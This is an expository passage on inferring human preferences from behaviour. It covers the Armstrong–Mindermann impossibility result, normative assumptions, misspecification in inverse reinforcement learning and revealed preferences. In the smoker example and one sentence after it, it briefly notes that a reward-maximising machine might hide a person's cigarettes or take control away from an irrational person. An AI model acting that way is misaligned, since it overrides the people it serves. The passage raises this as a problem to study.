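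For the chess player, the table covers every game they could ever play and every answer they would give to questions about their moves. Its predictions are perfect, so the observer can't make progress by the usual method of looking for a more accurate model. A program that followed the table would lose the queen in the same positions where the player does. To do better on the player's behalf, the program has to know which moves are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of people's errors "the main affair".

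Most such models treat errors as random noise. Christiano suspects that an accurate account of how people fail to pursue their goals rationally would be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. People may not even have a suitable goal to measure those failures against. Christiano's best guess is that a principled answer to what the brain optimises would be something like reproductive success, which a machine should not pursue on anyone's behalf. A simple error model can be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

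### Planners and rewards

Christiano gives reasons to expect difficulty but no proof. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove part of the claim. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner. The planner is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including skill, biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. Applying it to the person's reward function gives the person's policy:

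p(R) = π

The observer knows π completely and has to recover p and R. Any pair that satisfies the equation is compatible with everything the person does.

Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. To prove this, choose any policy π and any reward function R, and let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. Nobody would accept this planner as an account of a real person, but the person's behaviour alone gives an observer no reason to reject it.

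Suppose the chess player faces two positions and has two possible moves in each, one that keeps the queen and one that loses it. When a rook threatens the queen from the next square, the player keeps it. When a bishop threatens it from the far corner, the player loses it. At least five pairs fit this policy:

| Pair | Rewards for keeping and losing the queen, nearby rook | Rewards for keeping and losing the queen, distant bishop | How the planner chooses |
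|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to win but misses distant threats | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | Higher reward if the threat is near, lower if it is distant |
| The same pair with both parts reversed | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | Lower reward if the threat is near, higher if it is distant |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Keeps the queen from the rook and loses it to the bishop, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy planner | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Higher immediate reward |
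| Anti-greedy planner, reversed reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Lower immediate reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. With the indifferent planner, the player wants nothing and moves by rote. With the greedy planner, they want to make exactly the moves they make. With the anti-greedy planner, they make each move because they dislike it.

A machine built to help this player would warn them about the bishop if it used the first pair, but would try to stop them saving the queen from the rook if it used the reversed pair. If it modelled the player as greedy, it would leave them alone, since all of their moves would be perfect. If it modelled them as anti-greedy, it would oppose every move.

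The Boltzmann rule in earlier sections assumes that β is positive, which means that people tend to pick the better option. This is sensible, but researchers can't learn it from the trips of the commuter who takes route A on eight days in ten. In a single choice, changing the sign of both β and the rewards leaves every probability unchanged, so the commuter may prefer A by 1.39 units and have a β of 1, or prefer B by 1.39 units and have a β of −1.

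The observer can't settle the matter by collecting more data of any kind, either. Suppose it starts out thinking that the chess player is equally likely to want to win or to lose, and that there is a 99% chance the player's planner pursues its reward perfectly and a 1% chance it does the exact opposite. The player then plays to win. Either the player wants to win and pursues that goal, or wants to lose and does the opposite, and the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the first explanation. A thousand more games would leave the odds unchanged, because both explanations predict the same moves. Watching the player in a different game could resolve some of the ambiguity in the previous section, but it wouldn't change these odds, which come entirely from what the observer believed about planners beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought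 to be from what is without a further premise.

### How much a wrong reward could cost

A machine that doesn't know which reward function is right might look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that this approach can't guarantee that the machine will do very well. Its example is a household robot whose reward sensor shows the maximum whenever the robot stands in the shower. The sensor may have short-circuited, but if any reading could be wrong, the shower may really be good and the readings for baking cakes may be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people by treating behaviour as a corrupted signal of what somebody wants.

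The proof pairs each reward function R, with values between 0 and 1, with its reverse, 1 − R. If a policy earns G over t steps under R, it earns t − G under the reverse. Let M be the most that any policy could earn under R, and m the least. The machine's regret is then

M − G if R is right, and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m if its reverse is right.

The two regrets add up to M − m, so the larger is at least (M − m)/2. The theorem uses the environment where M − m is greatest, so M − m is the largest regret any policy could have.

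Take a ten-step task with M = 9 and m = 1. A machine that maximises R has no regret if R is right and a regret of 8 if its reverse is right. A machine that hedges and earns 5 under R has a regret of 4 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee less. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely it is. An observer that is confident people rarely work against their own interests can give the reversed reward very little weight.

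### Why simplicity may not help

Scientists often avoid absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Its most general formal version measures an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. Usually, each extra bit halves the explanation's initial probability.

One might expect this to eliminate the indifferent planner, which has to contain everything the person would ever do. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it is almost as short as any compatible pair can be:

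1. Take the shortest program that produces a compatible pair (p, R).
2. Add an instruction to apply p to R, which gives the policy π.
3. Add an instruction to build a degenerate pair from π. For the indifferent planner, this is to output π whatever the reward, and to set the reward to zero. For the greedy planner, it is to give a reward of 1 to the action that π takes and 0 to all others, and to choose the highest.

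The degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair, where c is the length of the added instructions. If the shortest pair took a million bits and the instructions took 100, a degenerate pair would need at most 1,000,100 bits. Reversing a sensible pair adds equally little length, because it takes only one minus sign in the planner and another in front of the reward.

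Armstrong and Mindermann prove these steps for any programming language in which the instructions are short, but they argue only informally that reasonable languages meet this condition. The proof also doesn't show that Occam's razor would choose a degenerate pair. If each bit halves the probability, 100 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about 10³⁰, so a sensible pair could still be by far the most probable if it were the shortest. A referee for NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2018, made the related criticism of an earlier draft that the constant could be large and that the number of pairs that count as simple grows exponentially with it.

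The argument therefore also requires that the pair people would consider sensible be much longer than the shortest one. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture, and support it partly by arguing that a sensible pair contains detailed information about how far the person falls short of their goals in every situation. In the degenerate pairs this information is trivial, because the person either never makes a mistake or always does. They also point out that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so choosing a particular sensible pair may require information that π doesn't contain. Finally, they note that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for extracting somebody's goals from their behaviour.

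Changing the measure of simplicity may not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent planner remains among the simplest explanations when slow programs count as more complex. The same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy planners if a planner can read the program that computes the reward. Machine-learning researchers usually encourage simplicity through regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's shorter version of the argument, notes that the proof doesn't clearly extend to regularisation, but thinks it suggests that regularisation would also be insufficient.

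### Could the sensible explanation be the simplest?

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A sensible pair may be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce human behaviour, which is complicated too. If people act by pursuing goals with limited skill, the shortest program for π may already contain p and R. The degenerate pairs would then be that program with a few unnecessary lines added. Everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove is consistent with this. Information about mistakes adds length only if the shortest program for the policy doesn't already contain it. The failure to find a simple rule is also weak evidence for the conjecture, since physicists haven't found a complete theory of the universe and few people conclude from this that simplicity is a bad guide in physics.

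Physics also has degenerate explanations. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but one could instead propose a law that lists everything that happens, with no initial conditions. If the argument against simplicity works for preferences, it seems to work for physics too, where most scientists would reject it.

Someone who only wants to predict events or behaviour doesn't need to divide the explanation correctly, but a machine that will maximise R does. Physicists also need the correct division when they ask what would have happened under other conditions, but they can often find it by running an experiment. Experiments wouldn't help the observer, because it already knows what the person would do in every situation and still can't tell p from R.

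The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. A search for short programs would skip a pointless double negative, but it isn't obvious which version contains one. A programmer can describe the same chess player as choosing the highest reward or the lowest penalty, in about the same number of symbols. In physics, such a choice of sign doesn't affect any prediction, but a machine that mistook the penalties for rewards would do the opposite of what the player wants.

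The result also depends on the programming language. The shortest programs for the same thing in two languages differ in length by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single 0 and every other pair is extremely long. Choosing the simplest pair would then give the right answer, but only because the designer had built that answer into the language. A language with built-in terms for wanting, forgetting and regretting might have a similar but weaker effect. Which languages count as reasonable is an open question.

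A comment below *Learning human preferences*, a follow-up to the paper, offers a more promising defence of simplicity. When two hockey teams switch sides at the start of the second period, almost every movement on the ice changes, but a description that includes what each team is trying to do needs only a small correction. An AI system that looks for compact descriptions might therefore discover something like preferences without being told to. The post's author agreed that this was possible and worth testing. If it works, the shortest program for a person's behaviour will have a part that resembles a set of goals, but someone will still have to recognise that part as the one a machine should serve.

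### Looking inside the agent

An observer that can see how an agent reaches its decisions has more evidence of what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a very strong hand at poker and will lose only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence to mean that he will. If her decision procedure estimates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she seems to want the money. If it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when she is likely to lose, she seems to want Bob to win.

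This works only if the observer can tell which part of the procedure estimates the chance of winning. Variable names might show this in a computer program, but a brain has none. *Learning human preferences* points out that even with a complete wiring diagram of the brain, an observer could assign the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" to its parts in more than one way. It suggests adding assumptions about each kind of part, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

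Sometimes even a full understanding of an agent's mechanism isn't enough to determine its preferences. Armstrong describes a machine that presses button 0 until an outsider presses button X, then presses button 1 until the outsider presses X again, and so on. The machine may want to press button 0, in which case X acts like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press button 1, in which case X frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or X may change which button it enjoys pressing. These rules for pressing buttons are the machine's entire program, so there is nothing more to discover about it. One could reasonably say that the machine has no preferences, and it is an open question how far the same is true of people.

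### Normative assumptions

Yet people infer one another's aims every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. Such an assumption favours one planner-reward pair over another that produces the same policy, so observing the policy can't confirm the assumption.

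In the discussion below *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a reader suggests that people understand others by using their own, similar brains to simulate them, which would explain why they find it harder when the other person's brain works very differently. People's success at understanding one another is good evidence that workable assumptions for inferring preferences exist. Their agreement about what someone wants is weaker evidence that they are right, because people who shared a mistaken assumption would also agree.

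One basic assumption is that people do better than chance at getting what they want. This excludes the anti-greedy planner and makes most reversed pairs implausible. Another is that regret is sincere, so if the chess player groans after losing the queen, the move was probably a mistake. But a parent who is letting a child win may also groan, to keep up the pretence. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* also suggests assuming that what people say and what they do should mostly agree, with rules for cases where they don't.

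Many judgements of rationality depend on a view of what should matter. *Normative assumptions*, a post from the same debate, describes a buyer who offers less for a product after hearing a low random number. Most people would call this a bias. If the buyer offers less because the seller insulted them, it is less clear that they are making a mistake. If the insult and the sale will also be broadcast to the world, the lower offer seems rational. The buyer behaves the same way each time, but people think public humiliation is a good reason to pay less and a random number isn't. A reader of the post observes that even someone who keeps losing money by trading in a circle might simply enjoy trading.

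Researchers can avoid writing all these assumptions by hand. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how rewards lead to behaviour from examples where the rewards are already known. This approach still assumes that the rewards in the examples are correct, and that the people in them make mistakes in much the same way as the people the machine will later observe.

It is easy to rule out any particular absurd pair, but much harder to show that a short list of rules leaves only acceptable pairs. The choice of rules also affects when a machine may overrule someone, because it determines what counts as a mistake. Suppose someone smokes twenty cigarettes a day and says they want to stop. A machine that treats smoking as their preference will buy more cigarettes, while one that treats it as a mistake may hide them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine built to maximise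 an irrational person's reward function would have a reason to take control away from them.

The smoker seems the right person to ask, but people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes Armstrong's proposal to collect many partial preferences, sort them by level and combine them from the top down. The smoker's wish not to want cigarettes would then take priority over the craving. This rule is plausible, but it is also a normative assumption, and some people would give the craving more weight. When a machine's decisions affect many people, there is a good case for having those people negotiate its standards, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. For a private habit, the smoker has a stronger claim to decide than the machine's designer, and a much stronger one than a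 tobacco company.

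## How errors in the model of a person distort the inferred reward

An observer may share most people's assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake, and still misjudge what a particular person wants. It needs a detailed model of how that person chooses, and no such model is right in every respect. Researchers call a mismatch between the model and how the person decides "misspecification". When the model can't account for an action, the observer can only adjust the reward to explain it, so it infers a preference the person doesn't have.

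### Common errors

If someone walks to a café and finds it closed, an observer that assumes people have full knowledge will assume they knew it was closed. As Steinhardt and Evans point out, such an observer can't explain the trip by a wish for coffee. It will infer that the person wanted a walk. A machine acting on this inference might suggest longer walks when the person only needed to know the opening hours. Similarly, if a person keeps forgetting a password and resetting it, the observer may conclude that they wanted to reset it.

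People also value the future inconsistently. With the discount factor γ used so far, each day of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion, so a plan that looks best today still looks best tomorrow. Many experiments suggest that people instead discount future rewards along a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. In a simple version, a reward of value v that is D days away is worth v/(1 + D) now.

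Suppose Alice has a paper to write. Writing it is worth −1 to her on the day she does it and +2.4 the day after, and she divides each value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Writing it today is therefore worth −1 + 2.4/2 = +0.2, while writing it tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.4/3 = +0.3, so she puts it off. She makes the same calculation each day until the last possible day, when the choice is between +0.2 and nothing, and she writes the paper. A consistent planner who cared as much as Alice would have written it on the first day.

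Steinhardt and Evans simulated a case like this with a nine-day deadline and two observers that inferred how much Alice cared about finishing. One assumed that she planned consistently, apart from random noise of unknown size. After six days of waiting, it was very confident that she didn't care. When she finished on the last day, it attributed her whole record to noise and returned to roughly its initial estimate. The other observer also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and never became confident that she didn't care. Skalse and Abate cite an earlier analysis of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for approximately hyperbolic agents, published in 2016 by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman.

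Hyperbolic discounting is only one explanation of such reversals. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* describes a dieter who chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. A fast, automatic process values the doughnut at 1 and the kale at 0. A slower, deliberate process values them at −1 and 1, and can override the automatic one, with a penalty of ψ for each unit of value the automatic process loses. If the dieter eats at once, kale is worth 1 − ψ and the doughnut −1, so they choose kale only if ψ is at most 2. If they order today for tomorrow, the automatic process discounts more steeply than the deliberate one (by a factor of 0.6 rather than 0.99), so they choose kale if ψ is at most 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. A dieter with a ψ of 3 therefore eats a doughnut today but orders kale for tomorrow.

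In a simulated grid world, such an agent may take a longer path that keeps it away from the doughnut, to avoid temptation later. An observer that assumes a single consistent reward function has to explain this choice by something else the agent likes about the longer path. The paper reports that standard IRL can infer the wrong goals from this behaviour and recommend changes that make the person worse off. The paper treats the deliberate process's values as the person's true interests, which is a normative assumption of the kind discussed in the previous section.

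Planning takes effort, so people plan only so far ahead. A driver who thinks no further than the next junction may turn onto a clear road that leads into a traffic jam. If the observer assumes that the driver planned the whole route, it will infer that the driver doesn't mind jams.

An observer can also be wrong about the world. A swimmer who wants to reach a jetty across a river will aim upstream of it, because the current carries them down. An observer that doesn't know about the current will think they want to reach a point further up the bank. The list of actions can also wrongly assume that the person chose each one. Steinhardt and Evans describe a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him in the cockpit. The blow may not reveal anything about what he values, but software that labels actions in videos has to treat it as a choice or leave it out.

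### Options the person never considered

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied observers that are wrong about which options a person was choosing between. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and never notices a cheaper pack that contains more peanuts. An observer that thinks the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

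An observer that starts with even odds, as in the Boltzmann calculation in the first section, would be 95% confident after three such purchases that the shopper prefers the flashy pack. But a shopper who sees only one pack will buy it whatever they prefer, so the purchases are no evidence of preference and the observer's confidence should have stayed at 50%.

Freedman and colleagues measured the effect in simulations. A simulated person demonstrated a route across a grid containing lava, and an observer inferred the person's reward function from it and planned its own route. The researchers compared the result with what the observer would have achieved if it had known which routes the person had considered. When they randomly chose both the list of routes the person considered and the list the observer assumed, the median loss was zero, and some errors improved the result. They proved that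 the gains and losses cancel on average if the person would demonstrate the same route from either list and each error is as likely as the one with the two lists swapped.

The losses were sometimes far larger when the observer both wrongly thought the person had considered the best route and was unaware of some routes the person had considered. In such cases, the observer could infer the opposite of the truth.

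In another test, the researchers gave the simulated person a realistic bias. The person took the word "goal" to mean the place where a route must end, so they never considered a route that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere. The person demonstrated a long route through some lava, and the observer assumed they had chosen it from all possible routes. This mistake lost the observer 0.67 units, when reaching the goal was worth 2.

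Some errors of this kind are easy to detect. If a person does something the observer thought impossible, the observer knows that its list of the person's options is wrong and can switch to a safe default. It gets no such warning when the list includes an option the person never thought of, because it sees only that the person didn't take it.

### Why good predictions don't reveal the error

A model can predict a person's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about their preferences. In Steinhardt and Evans's earlier example of the 99 boring days, a model in which the person enjoys boring work is wrong only about day 100. A model that includes the right goal, but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it, might mispredict two days. Anyone who chose between these models by accuracy would choose the one with the wrong preference. The longer the plan, the less a correct prediction of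 the final day adds to a model's accuracy.

Real behaviour contains more detail than this, and a model with the right goal should predict those details better. Somebody studying for an exam, for example, reads different things in a different order from somebody who reads textbooks for fun. Steinhardt and Evans accept this, but a model can contain more of the truth and still predict less accurately if it is also wrong about more of the details. In their example, linguists had good reasons to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet language models built on such trees predicted the next word less well than simple models that only looked at the preceding words.

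Incomplete data can make the problem worse. A website may record that someone reads course notes every evening for months, but it is much less likely to record the exam or the job that followed. Many companies also have short records of a great many people rather than long records of a few. Short records don't show whether two people who behave differently on the same day have different plans or are at different stages of the same plan.

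Steinhardt and Evans suggest that observers give extra weight to predictions closely tied to the reward. In the example above, that would mean judging a model mainly by day 100, but someone has to know in advance which day matters.

### Telling beliefs from preferences

The walker at the closed café wanted a drink and had a false belief about its opening hours. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns to explain why behaviour alone doesn't separate the desire from the belief. In the earlier example with 100 states and four actions, a policy supplies 300 numbers, but a full description of where the agent believes each action leads takes about 40,000, not counting the rewards.

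Economists often deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. An analyst can then estimate those probabilities from data and treat them as the person's beliefs. The assumption is reasonable for a fleet manager who has watched engines wear out for years, but it rules out the café visitor's mistake by definition.

If the observer knows the reward, it can infer beliefs instead, as Anderson and colleagues did in the tennis study from the previous section. If the reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, the directions in which players serve show how they think each direction affects their chances of winning.

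Suppose a server chooses between two directions with a β of 10 and serves wide 73% of the time. The odds are e to 1, so β times the difference in value is 1, and the difference is 0.1. If the only reward is winning the game, the server must believe that serving wide raises their chance of winning it by ten percentage points. Without a known reward, the same record would also fit a server who thinks both directions equally good but enjoys serving wide. The result also depends on β, since a β of 5 would imply a difference of 20 points. Even with the reward known, Anderson and colleagues needed further assumptions about the form of the beliefs. Few activities outside sport and games have a reward that an observer can safely assume.

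### What each standard model tolerates

Since every model is somewhat wrong, it would help to know how much error an observer can afford. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise answer for the three usual behavioural models. Suppose a person with reward function R chooses according to the model g, while the observer assumes a different model, f. The observer sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward function R̂ that would produce the same policy under f:

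f(R̂) = g(R)

The model f is robust to the error if every R̂ that satisfies this equation is close enough to R. Skalse and Abate's looser standard of closeness requires R̂ and R to have the same optimal policies, and their stricter one requires R̂ and R to rank all possible policies in the same order.

| Model the observer assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
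|---|---|---|
| The person is optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

Boltzmann rationality does well by the looser standard. A commuter might like route A best, then B, then C, but take A on 50% of days, B on 20% and C on 30% because C is the road they know. The observer will correctly infer that A is best, but it will also rank C above B, so it will recommend the wrong road if A closes. Alice fails even the looser standard, because on eight of the nine days she waits when starting work would be best for her.

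These standards don't distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one, so Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced them with a distance, d, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. To compute d, they remove from each reward function everything that has no effect on the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping and overall scale, and measure how far apart the remainders are. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are close to 0.5, which means they are almost unrelated. The loss from following R̂ instead of R is at most proportional to d.

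Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan studied the same question in 2022, using the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards. Skalse and Abate object that doubling every reward increases this distance without changing any decision. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are very close by this measure but lead to opposite actions. They add that many of the 2022 results depend on a technical condition called strong log-concavity, and that Hong and colleagues left open whether it usually holds.

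Using their own distance, Skalse and Abate proved that the Boltzmann model keeps the error within ε exactly when, for every reward function R,

g(R) = f(t(R)), with d(R, t(R)) ≤ ε

where t is some way of altering reward functions. The person must behave exactly as a Boltzmann-rational person with slightly different preferences would. Someone who overestimates every journey time by 5% passes this test, because they act like a person who dislikes travelling 5% more. Alice doesn't pass. A consistent planner would wait eight days and then work only if they had quite different preferences from hers, such as a taste for last-minute rushes.

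### How a tiny error can become a large one

A wrong β does not harm the ranking, but a wrong discount factor can. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that even a nearly correct discount factor might not give nearly correct results, though they had supposed in 2023 that it would. If the observer's assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, no one can guarantee an error below 0.5. The only exception is an environment where actions do not affect where the agent goes.

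As in the earlier café example, a reward for arriving and a penalty for leaving cancel at only one discount factor. Suppose the walker's real discount factor is 0.90 but the observer assumes 0.89. A reward of 890 for entering the café and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it cancel at the assumed discount factor, since 0.89 × 1,000 = 890. At the real one, the total is 890 − 900 = −10, so the reward function wrongly implies that the walker would give something up to avoid the café. With both signs reversed, it wrongly implies that they would give something up to go in. The walker's behaviour doesn't limit how large the reward and penalty can be, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

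Wrong transition probabilities have the same effect, by the mechanism of the slippery grid in that section, even if the error is about a single action in a single state. For example, an observer might think that two outcomes of an action are equally likely when the first happens 51% of the time. If the rewards for those outcomes are +1,000 and −1,000, the observer calculates an average of 0, but the true average is +20.

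Errors in the recorded policy can reverse the inferred preference. A commuter who takes route A on 50.1% of days prefers A, and one who takes it on 49.9% prefers B, but no realistic number of trips would distinguish them. The error matters little to someone so evenly divided, who hardly cares which road they take, but Skalse and Abate's distance doesn't reflect how strong a preference is. Skalse and Abate prove that requiring every reward function to have a minimum size wouldn't exclude such people, either in the Boltzmann model or in any other where small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour. A reward function can be large because of shaping, while the part that determines choices remains tiny.

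These are again worst cases, and a preference for small or simple rewards would rule out a bonus of 890 for entering a café. Skalse and Abate point out that a wrong discount factor no longer matters if only one transition carries any reward. But any such restriction must still allow the person's true reward function, and it is hard to check whether it does.

A machine can also avoid harm by planning with the same wrong discount factor and transition probabilities that it used to infer the reward. By the Boltzmann rule, the action it values most in each state will then be the one the person takes most often, which for a Boltzmann-rational person is the best action. Problems arise when somebody corrects the errors without repeating the inference, or moves the machine to a new environment. The Nottingham gate in Google's map posed the same danger, because the learned bonus for that road was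 useful only while the map was wrong.

### Do better models help?

In 2021, Lawrence Chan and colleagues tried IRL with many models of human behaviour from psychology. They confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and found that the errors shrink as the model improves. The second finding is encouraging because, under the worst-case theorems, a better model might bring no benefit until it is perfect.

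Writing those models by hand takes a lot of work because psychologists have identified many biases. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues therefore tested whether a machine could learn the biases from data, with one step for the behavioural model and another for the reward. They concluded that the approach faces significant practical difficulties. Learning both from a single record of behaviour, with only a preference for simplicity to separate them, runs into the problem described in the previous section. In 2021, Luca Viano and colleagues designed an algorithm specifically to reduce the effect of wrong transition probabilities.

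Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested a better model of planning on human data. In one simulator, 52 people guided a pedestrian across a road with traffic. In another, 47 people drove a car on a three-lane motorway and tried to overtake. The comparison included a standard method, adversarial IRL, which trains a reward function and a policy together until a second network cannot reliably distinguish the policy's actions from the person's. The method assumes that people take the whole future into account.

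Kim and colleagues instead trained several policies on one shared reward function. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps, from 2 to 10 for the pedestrians and from 12 to 24 for the drivers, and uses a rough estimate of later rewards. Another network weights the policies according to the situation. The table shows the share of actions each method predicted correctly on road layouts and traffic scenarios kept out of the training data.

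| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Planning depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Planning depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The gain over the standard method was substantial. A version in which foresight varied only between episodes had as many parameters but predicted less well, so part of the gain comes from letting foresight vary from moment to moment. Yet a model that simply copied people's behaviour, with no reward function, predicted best in both tasks. For the drivers, a simple rule based on the time to a collision did as well as the copying model.

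Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred planning depth with questionnaire answers to see whether it reflects something real about people. More anxious pedestrians varied their depth less (correlation −0.30), but the relation was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for each person's score. More impulsive drivers changed their depth more when another car was close ahead. The corresponding result for pedestrians was weaker and not significant.

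The new planning model changed the predictions much more than it changed the rewards. On average, its inferred rewards correlated with those of the standard method at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Two training runs of the new method correlated with each other only slightly more, at about 0.80 and 0.87. So a wrong assumption about planning doesn't seem to have reversed the inferred preferences here, though in theory it could have. The evidence is limited, because two methods that share most of their assumptions can agree and both be wrong. A high correlation between rewards also doesn't guarantee that they rank policies in the same order.

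Human data show that the standard models are wrong. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Manu Orsini and colleagues, who found detectable differences between real people's behaviour and behaviour generated from those models. It is much harder to tell how far the inferred rewards are from the truth, because nobody can directly observe a person's reward function. The large errors that Freedman's team and Steinhardt and Evans describe come from simulated people whose preferences the researchers had chosen.

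Inferred rewards can be partly checked on real people when their task has a known score. The pedestrians in Kim and colleagues' data, for example, earned points for moving forward and finishing early, and lost points for collisions. Even a large gap between the inferred rewards and the points would be hard to interpret, because the behavioural model might be wrong or the participants might have cared about something other than the score.

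## When choices are a poor guide to what people want

An observer with a perfect model of how somebody chooses could infer the reward function behind their behaviour and still not know whether to help them maximise it. Suppose someone picks up their phone at eleven at night and watches short videos until one. The next morning they say they wanted to be asleep by half past eleven. If they had known how tired they would be and thought about it calmly, they might have settled on midnight. Something they never considered, such as ringing a friend, might have done them the most good.

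People use the word "preference" to mean what a person chooses, what they say they want, what they would want on reflection, or what is good for them. Economists call the first revealed preferences and the second stated preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a reward function could represent any of the four, but that IRL in its usual form recovers revealed preferences.

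An observer can record people's choices and statements, but not the preferences they would have on reflection. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought the judgement that counts is that of someone "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". Nobody is ever quite in that state, so an observer never sees the behaviour it would produce. Philosophers also disagree about whether what is good for a person depends at all on what they want. A machine meant to benefit people therefore has to treat their choices only as evidence of what is good for them.

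### Choice as the definition of preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of the consumer that made no claims about what goes on in people's heads. It rests on a consistency condition. If a shopper buys basket x when she could have afforded basket y, she must not buy y on another day when she could afford x. Suppose x costs £20 and y £18 on Monday, and she buys x. If x costs £17 and y £19 on Friday and she buys y, she has broken the condition, because she could have had x for £2 less. Hendrik Houthakker proved in 1950 that a shopper whose purchases never conflict in this way, even through a chain of baskets, buys as if she were maximising a utility function.

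Amartya Sen objected that people often choose for reasons other than what they would like best. In an example he published in 1993, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in the fruit basket but would have taken one if there had been two. These choices are inconsistent by Samuelson's condition, but good manners explain them. Sen had criticised the theory on similar grounds in 1973, and in 1977 he distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone who tries to stop torture because the thought of it makes them ill is acting from sympathy, and will feel better if they succeed. If it doesn't upset them but they try to stop it because it is wrong, they are acting from commitment, and may end up worse off. Habit also weakens the link between choice and benefit, since a commuter may take route A today only because they took it yesterday.

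In a 2012 book, the philosopher Daniel Hausman put more emphasis on how beliefs shape choices. Romeo drinks poison because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead, even though he would rather live with her than die. Hausman defines preferences as a person's overall ranking of the options, with duty already taken into account, so on his view someone who helps out of commitment does prefer to help. He also distinguishes satisfying people's preferences from benefiting them. He argues that preferences are good evidence of a person's welfare only if that person is well informed, judges well and has their own benefit in mind.

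Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer replied bluntly on behalf of economics in 2008. They argued that economists study choices, that "preference" is shorthand for a pattern in those choices, and that evidence about people's minds can't refute a theory that makes no claims about them. If the guest won't take the last apple, an economist can list "the last apple" as a separate option and predict the guest correctly. But if options are described finely enough, no choice could contradict the theory. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel were more conciliatory in 2009. They kept choice as the guide to welfare but set aside choices that people make when they are confused or misled, and ranked one option above another only if people never choose the lower one when both are available. This leaves many options unranked, and somebody has to decide which choices to set aside.

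Gul and Pesendorfer's reply is enough for an observer that only predicts the guest's choices. But a machine acting on the guest's behalf needs to know that the guest would like an apple, because it could fetch one from the kitchen.

### What a feed learns from its readers

Recommender systems, which select the posts, videos and products that people see online, infer preferences from behaviour on a very large scale. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by the predicted chance of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering for at least two minutes. In the company's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed. Yet in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans surveyed said they preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones. The heaviest users preferred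 algorithmic feeds, by 44% to 38%.

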